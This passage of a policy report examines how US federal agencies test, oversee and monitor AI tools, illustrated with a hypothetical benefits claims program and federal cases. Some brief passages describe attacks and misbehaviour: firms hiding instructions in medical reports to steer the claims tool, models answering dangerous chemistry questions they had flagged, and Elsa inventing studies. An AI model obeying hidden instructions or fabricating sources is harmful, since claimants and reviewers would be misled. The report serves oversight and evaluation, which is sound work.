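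Suppose an agency writes 200 politically sensitive questions and asks two panels with different politics to mark a chatbot's answers as neutral or biased. If the panels disagree about 30 answers, the same chatbot might score 95% with one panel and 80% with the other. Repeating the test or adding more questions wouldn't settle which score is right, because the panels disagree about what neutral means. The agency could pick one panel and set a pass mark, but the vendor would then be meeting that panel's idea of neutrality.

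GSA's first draft of the clause, in March 2026, allowed the government to end a contract for cause if a vendor failed to meet the principles. It also let the government test for bias without disclosing its methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird noted that the June draft still allowed undisclosed benchmarks. Hiding the test questions makes sense, but a vendor also needs to know what standard it must meet. The claims program could keep its test claims private while publishing the permitted error rate, the kinds of claim in the test and the rule for marking an answer wrong. An agency testing for neutrality can't do the same until it has a rule for marking answers wrong.

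In the final clause, GSA removed most references to the principles. Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and vendors must provide on request any documents and testing methods related to the principles.

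Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the changes (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She said they reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually, but that GSA was limited in what it could change while the president's order stands. Civil liberties groups were also relieved, but less so. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and worries that officials could use the phrase to reject content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the new wording to put political pressure on a vendor, but with less scope to do so than under the drafts. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements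 but said some terms could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

Some of the remaining wording is fairly easy to test. For example, the claims program could take 200 claims, remove the medical report that decides each one, and count how often the tool recommends a decision without noting that anything is missing. Experienced caseworkers with different politics would probably agree about nearly all the results. An agency could write similar tests for accuracy, but testing for "ideological content" would be much harder. Until people agree on a test, a vendor's statement that its model is neutral is very weak evidence.

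### What federal laboratories can test

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) program avoids some of the problems with vendors' own scores by testing models on data hidden from their developers. Developers volunteer the models, and other organizations volunteer the data. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) explains that this approach limits contamination and lets developers compare their models on the same data.

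In the first of AITE's four planned phases, NIST is testing models that analyze images, with one task each from quantum science, genomics and public safety. It will accept very few other tests or models during this phase, while it works out how to collaborate with outside partners, and only a small number in the second. None of the first three tasks resembles deciding a benefit claim. Participation is also voluntary, so the developer whose model NIST most wants to test may not take part.

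The program could eventually bring its own data to AITE. If it removed the names from 2,000 claims its staff had already decided, and NIST agreed to use them, several vendors could compete on a test none of them had seen. The program would still have to test the finished product built on the winning model.

GSA also does some shared testing. Its officials told GAO that they run performance tests on leading models for USAi and track the results over time, partly to see whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices. The results could help the claims program choose two or three models to examine more closely.

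CAISSI, NIST's center for advanced AI, has more access to the leading developers, but it mainly studies threats to national security. In August 2024, under its original name, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it receive major new models before and after their release. It also developed a chemistry benchmark with Scale AI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark's 600 questions, which experts wrote to have both harmless and harmful uses. The benchmark is partly meant to measure how much a model could help a novice make something dangerous.

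Scale tested about 30 models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best were right on about 67% of questions. The models usually answered a question even when they had identified it as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Similarly, a claims tool in a benefits office might correctly flag a medical report that looks altered but still recommend approval, so the program should test what the tool recommends as well as what it detects.

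Scale kept the test data private, as NIST does with AITE. Scale also sells testing services to private companies, so anyone comparing the 30 results would want to know which developers are its customers. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government should analyze the results and make the policy decisions itself.

Outsiders can't easily check how the government reviews AI tools. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of a new White House process for advanced AI were confidential. White House officials had said that, for now, the government would review only closed models for security risks, not models that anyone can download.

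Some of this secrecy is justified. A full report on how a model helped someone design a chemical weapon would itself be dangerous, and companies are more likely to share an unreleased model if their competitors won't read about it. But a benefits manager learns very little from being told only that the government has tested a model. An agency that wants to buy the model needs to know which version the evaluators tested, whether the safeguards were on, what kinds of attack they tried and whether they found anything that should affect the agency's own use. The evaluators could probably put that on one page and leave out the details the agency doesn't need.

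### Auditors by the end of December

The newest federal plan relies on outside auditors. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies and President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

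The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor can start by checking whether a company follows its own rules, but a company with lax rules could pass that check more easily. Common standards, if they are specific enough, should make the results easier to compare. The companies also choose their own auditors. Because the Accord is voluntary, its main penalty for a poor audit may be embarrassment.

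Even a thorough audit under the Accord would answer only some of the claims program's questions. If an auditor confirms that the developer limits who can change its model, tests each version before release and investigates reports of harm, the program could worry less about a careless update or a corrupt employee. It still wouldn't know how often the tool misreads a handwritten claim, whether caseworkers notice, or what happens when a firm hides instructions in a medical report. The vendor may also be a small company that rents its model from one of the six companies, in which case the audit covers the model's developer but the vendor itself remains unaudited.

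An audit of the claims tool itself would need the program's own claims, the vendor's records and permission to test the live system. The program could pay for the audit and make the vendor's cooperation a condition of the contract. For a tool that affects a million people a year, the audit would cost a small fraction of what wrong decisions cost.

### Who tests military AI

The Defense Department doesn't have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, and GAO had to choose its military examples from a classified list of more than 200 activities. M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems, so its rules on testing don't apply to many of the department's most dangerous uses. The people who build or buy a system usually test it first, sometimes with help from contractors. The Army, for example, has a contract for test and evaluation services in Project Linchpin, which provides AI infrastructure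 for the department.

How the department buys AI affects what it can test. In July 2025, it signed "other transaction agreements" worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. These agreements are generally exempt from federal purchasing rules. They can attract companies that don't normally work for the government, but GAO has found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency. The agreements don't always include the usual protections, so officials have to decide which ones to ask for. If officials forget to ask for the right to test a new version, the department may not have it.

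The Defense Department first funded Maven, a program that uses AI to find objects in military imagery, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology as quickly as possible. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs the program, told GAO that they later couldn't hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables because the contracts didn't contain clear requirements. They are now adding measures of model performance before they award the next contracts. Getting the tool quickly may well have helped soldiers who needed it, but for some time the government was paying for a product that had no contractual standard to meet.

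The department also has testers who are supposed to be independent of the people buying the weapons. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The Army, Navy and Air Force run most operational tests, in which ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions. The office reviews test plans for major programs, judges whether the tests were adequate, and reports the results to the secretary of defense and Congress. For an AI system that identifies targets, the office could ask whether the tests included smoke, decoys and an enemy trying to deceive the system.

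In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He said a review had found redundant functions, and he expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. Some overlap is likely when one group of testers reviews another group's work, and the cut did not stop the services from running their own tests.

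But a service that wants a new weapon has some of the same incentives as the benefits manager with a backlog. The independent office's job is to notice when a test was too easy, and it now has fewer people while the department is buying more AI. Each AI system also takes more work to test, because testers must retest each new version. With 46 people, the office will probably have to examine fewer systems or do so less closely.

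## When federal AI tools err, does human review catch it?

Even good testing lets some errors through, and the usual safeguard is to have a person check the output. OMB requires suitable human oversight for high-impact AI, and in the claims program a caseworker signs every decision. But a caseworker can approve a wrong recommendation or overturn a right one.

### Eight thousand errors with a signature

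Suppose the claims tool is wrong on 2% of claims, or 20,000 a year, and caseworkers catch 60% of those errors. The other 8,000, or 0.8% of all claims, become final decisions. If caseworkers also overturn 0.5% of the correct recommendations, they add 4,900 errors, for a total of 12,900 wrong decisions a year. If they overturned 1.3% of the correct recommendations, they would add about 12,700 errors while removing 12,000, and the program would make slightly fewer errors by accepting every recommendation.

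At half an hour per claim, this review takes 250 full-time caseworkers, or about 42 hours of work for each error they catch. An agency with long phone waits might help more people by moving some of those reviewers to the phones. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) models Missouri's food assistance call centers, where people who give up waiting can lose their benefits for procedural reasons. The state estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to get waits below two minutes.

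The program can't assume that caseworkers will catch 60% of the tool's errors, and their past accuracy is a poor guide to the catch rate. A caseworker who decides 97% of claims correctly on her own may catch far fewer than 97% of the tool's errors, because the tool may go wrong on claims that are also hard for people, and because seeing a recommendation may change how she reads the file. To measure the catch rate, the program could insert 300 recommendations it knows are wrong into the normal queue and withdraw them before any decision goes out. If caseworkers catch 180 of them, the catch rate is 60%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points.

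Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as the tool improves. A caseworker who reads 16 claims a day will see an error about every three days if the tool is wrong 2% of the time, but only about every six weeks if it is wrong 0.2% of the time. Reviewers probably find it hard to keep looking carefully for something so rare. If the vendor halved the error rate from 2% to 1% but the catch rate fell from 60% to 30%, 7,000 errors per million claims would get through instead of 8,000.

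### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. For example, a caseworker makes an error of commission if she signs a wrongful denial that the tool recommended, and an error of omission if she overlooks a forged medical report because the tool didn't mention it.

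*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
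|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. All three groups also misrated nearly a fifth of those with a correct suggestion, so they made both of the mistakes that the claims program has to guard against.

These percentages don't apply directly to real work, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and a sensible agency wouldn't keep a tool that erred that often. But the experiment began with only ten correct suggestions, whereas a caseworker using a tool with a 2% error rate would see an average of about 49 correct recommendations in a row between errors.

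Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI recommendations helped them a lot, but incorrect ones made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labeled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they had a favorable view of AI. An agency could easily discourage corrections by accident, for example by letting a caseworker agree with the tool in one click but requiring her to write three paragraphs to disagree.

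There is some evidence that professionals do better than this in their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. When experts did work that resembled their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or didn't appear. This is encouraging for the claims program, whose caseworkers are experts. But Dratsch's radiologists were also experts, and a caseworker with six minutes per claim has some of the same reasons to hurry as an online worker.

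One way to reduce over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, is to have people decide before they see the recommendation. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the U.S. Military Academy at West Point and members of the public made an identification on their own and then saw advice. Automation bias, defined as switching to follow wrong advice, occurred at rates below 10% in both groups. But a caseworker who decides first has to read the whole claim, so the tool saves her hardly any time. The program could ask caseworkers to decide first on a random selection of claims and measure how often they sign a different decision after seeing the recommendation.

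Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* describes research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the claims tool recommends a denial because the income on page 4 is over the limit, a caseworker can look at page 4. If the tool says the medical evidence doesn't show an inability to work, she has to read the whole file to check, and a fluent explanation may persuade her not to. A confidence figure can also mislead her, since many models' confidence scores don't reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

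A short trial may not show how reviewers will behave later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned toward their old habits. The claims program should therefore measure the catch rate again once reviewers are used to the tool.

### When a person and a model do better together

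People can also ignore good advice from an AI tool. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

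Other trials have had better results. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists who used a model called AMIE made fewer errors than those who worked without it, and evaluators preferred their assessments. The cardiologists reported that 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented details), but they usually noticed them. The trial didn't test the model alone, so it doesn't show whether the cardiologists and the model together did better than the model would have by itself.

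In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. When the model's output was biased, the benefit to less experienced physicians was much smaller, and having the model reason further did not fix this.

In the blood disease study, the physicians who benefited were those who had something to learn from the model. In the cardiology trial, the doctors could also compare the model's statements with the patient's records. One noticed that the model had reported a feature of a heart scan that the scan report didn't explicitly mention. A benefits caseworker can make a similar check if the tool links each statement to a page in the file and she has time to open it. Training may also help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot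 in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that recent studies suggest larger benefits when physicians also learn how to work with AI.

The program could find out which of these results its own review resembles by having caseworkers decide some old claims without the tool and others with it, and running the tool alone on all of them. If the tool alone was the most accurate, review would be adding errors as well as cost. The program might still want a person to sign the decisions, so that claimants have someone to hold responsible, but it couldn't say that this made the decisions more accurate.

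### Five federal cases

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched its AI assistant, Elsa, on June 2, 2025, almost a month ahead of schedule. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, reported that the agency's commissioner, Martin Makary, claimed to have proof that the tool helped staff streamline their work. Even if it did, faster work does not show that the tool's answers are accurate. Some employees found Elsa accurate and helpful, but three told CNN that it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*.

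The FDA employees who used Elsa reviewed its output themselves and caught the errors. They had the advantage of knowing their field and being able to look up whether a study exists. But checking took time. One employee told CNN that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable", and another, quoted by Futurism, complained of wasting a lot of extra time on vigilance. Nobody knows how many other errors they missed. The FDA has since released newer versions of Elsa, so these complaints are not good evidence of how often it is wrong today.

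The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave its staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, that they could use with patient information. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by VA's inspector general, found that VA had not classed either tool as high-impact, so OMB's minimum practices, such as testing before use, did not apply. VA leaders compared the tools to search engines, but of 135 prompts that employees had shared with one another, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. VA had classed another tool, which it was piloting to draft notes from patient visits, as high-impact and applied those practices to it.

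The clinicians who used the chat tools were responsible for checking the output. The inspectors searched VA's patient safety reports, which number about 180,000 a year, for any mention of AI and found none. This is weak evidence that clinicians caught every serious error, because the reporting system had no category for AI and VA could not tell which records clinicians had written with a chat tool.

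Some of these errors are also hard to notice. VA OIG cites a 2025 test of AI-written clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues, who found a 1.5% rate of hallucinations and a 3.5% rate of omissions of relevant information. They considered 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions major, so the two kinds of major error were about equally common. A doctor reading the note may recognize an invented symptom, but she won't notice a missing one unless she checks the source. VA agreed to add AI to its safety reporting and to write rules for testing and monitoring chat tools in clinical use, with a target date of April 2027.

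VA also provides the clearest example of a tool that nobody had time to test. In March 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, assigned software engineer Sahil Lavingia to find nonessential VA contracts. He had no experience in health care or government. ProPublica reported that he finished the first version of an AI tool for this on his second day. The tool processed roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and labeled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE". It also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Just sorting the list by value would have revealed the identical figures, which added up to more than $34 billion.

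Lavingia said that VA employees reviewed the list and corrected the errors in contract values before anyone canceled a contract. VA said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed it multiple times. These reviews may have been thorough, but VA employees said that in an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia arrived, some of them had only hours to defend a service. One internal email from that round limited the justification to 255 characters.

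ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that VA had canceled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. It isn't clear whether VA would have kept them without the tool. Outsiders could examine the tool's mistakes only because a source gave reporters the code and the list.

In the fall of 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used AI to sort the résumés of new recruits. Those with law enforcement experience were supposed to take four weeks of training online, and the rest eight weeks in person. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* reports, citing an NBC News story based on two officials, that the tool chose the short course for anyone with the word "officer" in their résumé, including people who had written that they hoped to become ICE officers.

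A test on a few dozen résumés, including some from compliance officers and loan officers, would have exposed this mistake. The tool classed most of the new applicants as law enforcement officers, so the totals alone might also have raised suspicion. ICE found the mistake during the recruitment surge and began reviewing résumés by hand, but it had already sent some recruits to field offices. The officials didn't know how many, but said that field offices provide further training, which the affected recruits probably received.

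AI's role is least clear in the deadliest case. On February 28, 2026, a U.S. cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that over 170 people died, most of them children. According to a preliminary military assessment it describes, U.S. intelligence maps didn't show that the building, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school. It also reports that the site was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. However, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and called it "human error in wartime". The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed.

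Whichever account is right, nothing caught the error before the strike. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military, although comparing old and new satellite images would have shown new walls and a separate entrance. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that three sources told CNN about repeated warnings to verify the old intelligence again. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

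Adding another reviewer does little good if everyone relies on the same outdated record. Suppose the claims tool recommends a denial because a database lists a job that the claimant lost in March. The caseworker checks the same database, sees the same job and signs the denial. To catch the error, she needs a separate source, such as this month's wage records or a phone call to the claimant. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have suggested a similar check for the military, which would automatically compare targets with public services like Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

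### Too few people to check everything

On October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don’t have the resources anymore". The department lost about one in five of its employees in 2025, according to an analysis described by Farm Policy News. Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and report back, according to Will. He would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had analyzed its networks and was managing the risk well. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favored human review. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, and said that "you are still responsible for the consequences".

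Rojas is right that an agency can't have people check everything if it no longer has enough staff. If the claims program has only 50 caseworkers left and they must review every recommendation, they will mostly sign off without a proper review. But his conditions suit computer security, his field, better than benefit decisions. Minimal privileges can stop an agent from deleting records, and network monitoring might reveal that someone has taken control of it. Neither would show that the tool was wrongly denying benefits to people with an uncommon illness.

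Agencies can use fewer reviewers in several ways. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The table below compares some options for the claims program. It assumes that half of the tool's 20,000 errors are wrongful denials and half are wrongful approvals, and that caseworkers spend half an hour on each claim they review, catch 60% of the errors and overturn 0.5% of the correct recommendations.

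| Claims that caseworkers review | Full-time caseworkers | Wrongful denials a year | Wrongful approvals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All | 250 | 7,450 | 5,450 |
| A random 5% | 13 | About 9,900 | About 9,800 |
| The most doubtful 20%, if they contain half of the errors | 50 | About 7,700 | About 7,300 |
| Every recommended denial | 75 | 4,000 | 11,450 |

Random sampling corrects very few errors, but the program can use it to estimate how many there are. Each of the 13 caseworkers would have a manageable number of claims and could decide them without seeing the recommendation. Sampling is therefore useful alongside any of the other plans but does not replace them.

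Sending doubtful claims to staff looks like the best use of 50 people, but only if someone can tell which claims are doubtful. If the fifth of claims selected for review contained no more errors than any other fifth, caseworkers would catch 2,400 errors a year instead of 6,000. The program could select claims with features that its tests have linked to errors, such as handwriting or a foreign pension, or claims on which two runs of the tool disagree.

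Reviewing only the recommended denials protects claimants best. It leaves fewer wrongful denials than reviewing everything, because caseworkers who never see the recommended approvals can't wrongly overturn them. Compared with full review, it would need 175 fewer caseworkers but would approve 6,000 more people who don't qualify, at a cost of $72 million a year. Under these assumptions, full review would cost less overall unless each additional caseworker costs more than about $410,000 a year, although an agency with a hiring freeze may not be able to hire them.

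The program could also limit the tool to gathering documents and marking the relevant pages, so caseworkers would have no recommendation to defer to. If this saved them ten minutes per claim, the program would need about 167 caseworkers. Whether claimants would be better off depends on how accurate caseworkers are without a recommendation. If they decide 3% of claims wrongly, as in the earlier example, the program would make 30,000 errors a year, which is 10,000 more than the tool would make with nobody checking it.

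## How long does the evidence last once the tool is in use?

Suppose the claims program tested its tool in January, found an error rate of 1%, and began using it on every claim. That error rate applies to one version of the tool, with one set of instructions, on claims like those in the sample. By summer the tool, its instructions and the claims may all have changed, while the impact assessment still gives the January figure.

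| What changes | Example | Would the program hear about it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The vendor switches to a newer version | Usually, if the contract requires notice |
| Instructions or connected software | The company that turns scanned pages into text updates its product | Only if somebody keeps track of such changes |
| Claimants | A factory closes and many former workers claim for the same lung disease | Not directly |
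| Policy | Congress raises the income limit | Yes, but staff must work out how it affects the tool |
| Caseworkers | After months of good recommendations, they check fewer files | No |
| Attackers | A filing firm discovers a new hidden instruction | No |

Claimants, policy, caseworkers and attackers can all change while the product stays the same. Even a vendor that reports every product update can't warn the program about those changes.

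### How much performance has moved in practice

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, although the older GPT-3.5 improved. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A programmer could delete the marks, but an automatic system that ran the code directly would have stopped working.

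Those models are long obsolete, and current ones are far better at both tasks. But a new version can still get worse in one respect while improving in others, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 did in the earlier example.

Performance can also decline when nobody changes the model. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues built seven models to predict kidney injury in VA hospitals and tested them on patients from the next nine years. The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated the risk itself, partly because kidney injuries became less common. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the problem, and one that treated everyone above a 10% predicted risk would have treated more and more people unnecessarily.

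Epic, a maker of medical records software, reported that its sepsis warning system had discrimination of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital, where the system missed 67% of patients with sepsis. The hospital switched it off in April 2020 because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients and caused many false alerts. Hospitals usually learn within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a benefits program may wait months for an appeal, so it would probably notice a similar decline in its own tool much later.

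### Which changes require a new assessment

M-25-21 requires agencies to reassess high-impact AI after a "significant modification". The memo defines this as an update to the AI, or to the conditions or context in which an agency uses it, that "meaningfully alters the AI's impact". The change must be large enough that earlier evaluations, training or documentation would mislead the tool's users, its overseers or the people it affects.

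Suppose the program starts using the claims tool to decide whether existing recipients should keep their benefits. This is a significant modification even if the vendor changes nothing, because the definition includes a significant change in purpose. If the vendor moves the same model and settings to a different data center, the earlier tests should still apply.

A new model version is harder to classify. Suppose it cuts overall errors from 10,000 a year (1%) to 8,000 (0.8%), but errors on the 100,000 handwritten claims rise from 1,000 (1%) to 3,000 (3%). The program should treat this update as significant, even though an official who looks only at the total could reasonably call it a routine improvement. A caseworker who relies on the old evaluation would now underestimate how often the tool gets handwritten claims wrong.

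The program can't know any of this until it has tested the new version separately on each type of claim, but it has to reassess the tool only after a significant change. The memo's monitoring requirement partly addresses this problem, but only where monitoring is feasible. The program could run a quick test after every update to find out which updates need a full reassessment.

### Before a new version goes live

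The program should start by keeping the model on one version where it can. Many developers let customers choose between a dated version of a model and a name that always points to the latest one. The dated version is better for deciding claims because the program can choose when to change it. The program should also record the tool's instructions, settings and connected software, since a change to any of them could affect its recommendations. The program can't keep one version forever, because developers retire old models and the vendor may have to fix a security flaw quickly.

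When an update arrives, staff run it on the private set of claims they have already decided. Engineers call this a regression set, because it shows whether anything has stopped working. It should include handwritten claims, foreign pensions, and some claims with hidden instructions. Staff need to check which answers changed as well as the total number of errors. On 299 claims, a tool with a 1% error rate makes about three errors and one with a 2% error rate makes about six, a difference that could easily be chance. The set is good at catching a large break, such as a new version that can't read one form, but poor at catching a doubling of the error rate.

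The regression set also becomes less reliable over time. If Congress raises the income limit, some of the old answers become wrong, and if the vendor sees the claims often enough, it may train a later version of the tool on them. The program could replace a quarter of the set every three months with newly decided claims.

A side-by-side run is much more sensitive to a change in the tool. For one day, the old and new versions both process all 4,000 incoming claims, but caseworkers see only the old version's recommendations. Since the tool recommends either approval or denial, exactly one version is right whenever they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 80 claims. Staff decide those 80 without knowing which version recommended what, and find that the new version was wrong on 55 and the old one on 25. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen in about one run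 in a thousand.

The new version therefore made 30 more errors in 4,000 claims, an increase of 0.75 percentage points. Staff found this by reading 80 claims, which takes one person five days. They would have to read more than 1,300 claims in an ordinary random sample to have an 80% chance of detecting the same increase. The method doesn't reveal claims that both versions get wrong, so it can show that an update is worse but not how good either version is. The program should also run the old version twice on the same claims, because an erratic tool will give different answers even without an update.

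### Watching the live claims

Tests before an update can't show whether the claims themselves have changed. To detect such a change, the program needs to audit a random sample of live claims and have experienced staff decide each one before they see the tool's recommendation.

The number of claims it needs depends on how small a change it wants to notice. Suppose the normal error rate, p₀, is 1%, and the program wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise to p₁, 2%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The usual approximation for the sample size is

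n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The result is about 800 claims. Because errors come in whole numbers, the program can't hit both targets exactly. If it raises an alarm at 13 errors in 800, it will detect the doubled rate 81% of the time and have a false alarm about 6% of the time. Waiting until 14 errors lowers these figures to 73% and 3%.

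While the program collects the sample, a tool with the doubled error rate makes 40 extra wrong recommendations every working day.

| Claims audited per day | Full-time reviewers | Working days to reach 800 | Extra wrong recommendations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 50 | About 3 | 16 | 640 |
| 100 | About 6 | 8 | 320 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 4 | 160 |

The smallest audit, at 20 claims a day, would still usually catch a serious failure, such as a jump in the error rate from 1% to 5%, in about four days, after checking about 80 claims. The larger audits are worth considering in the weeks after an update or a change in the law, when a problem is most likely.

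If staff check the total every day and raise an alarm whenever it seems high, they will raise many more false alarms than if they check once per 800 claims. With a running score called a cumulative sum chart, they don't have to wait for a full batch. For each wrong recommendation, auditors add 0.69, the natural logarithm of 0.02/0.01. For each right one, they subtract about 0.01, the logarithm of 0.99/0.98, but never let the score fall below zero. About 68 right recommendations cancel one error. The score usually stays low while the error rate is 1% and tends to climb if the rate reaches 2%. The program sets the alarm level in advance by simulating how often each level would cause a false alarm.

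Small groups need their own samples. The 20,000 claimants with an uncommon illness file about 80 claims a day, so an audit of 20 random claims a day would include only about 16 of theirs in 40 days. If their error rate rose from 1% to 25%, the overall rate would rise to only about 1.5%, and the 13-error alarm would go off about 40% of the time. Auditing another ten claims a day from this group would reveal a change that large within a few days. But if the program watches 20 groups, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The program should therefore confirm a group's alarm with a fresh sample from that group before blaming the tool.

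The audit and the regression set are more informative together. If live errors rise but the results on the regression set stay the same, the claims have probably changed, and returning to the old version won't help. If both get worse after an update, the update is the likely cause.

The program should write its stopping rule before it sees any results, because a manager with a backlog can easily find a reason to wait for another week of data. For example, the rule could require the program to return to the previous version and audit 200 more claims within two days if it finds 13 errors in 800 audited claims. If it finds 20 errors, or if the tool discloses one person's file to someone else even once, the rule could require the program to stop using the tool until a named official approves a restart. Twenty errors in 800 claims would be very unlikely if the true error rate were 1%.

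Switching back works only if the old version is still available and compatible with the program's other systems. The program could test this by switching to the old version for an hour every few months, as hospitals test their backup generators. It could also keep enough caseworkers to handle the most urgent claims without either version.

### Why complaints and appeals miss most errors

Appeals reveal only some of the program's errors, though the program already receives them at no extra cost and an audit is expensive. People rarely appeal when the program wrongly approves them. Many of those it wrongly denies don't appeal either, because they are ill, believe the denial is correct or can't face more forms.

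In the earlier example where caseworkers reviewed every claim, the program still made 12,900 wrong decisions a year, including 7,450 wrongful denials. Suppose 30% of the wrongly denied people appeal and 80% of those win. The program would learn about 1,788 errors, or 14% of all its wrong decisions, and it would learn about them late. If an update doubled the error rate in March and appeals took six months, the first clear sign would come in September.

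Appeals can also give a misleading picture of who is affected. A claimant with a lawyer is probably more likely to appeal than one who speaks little English, so the program might fix the errors that affect the first and never notice those that affect the second. Appeals can't provide an error rate, but they are still useful for finding new kinds of error, because a claimant knows things about her own case that an auditor doesn't.

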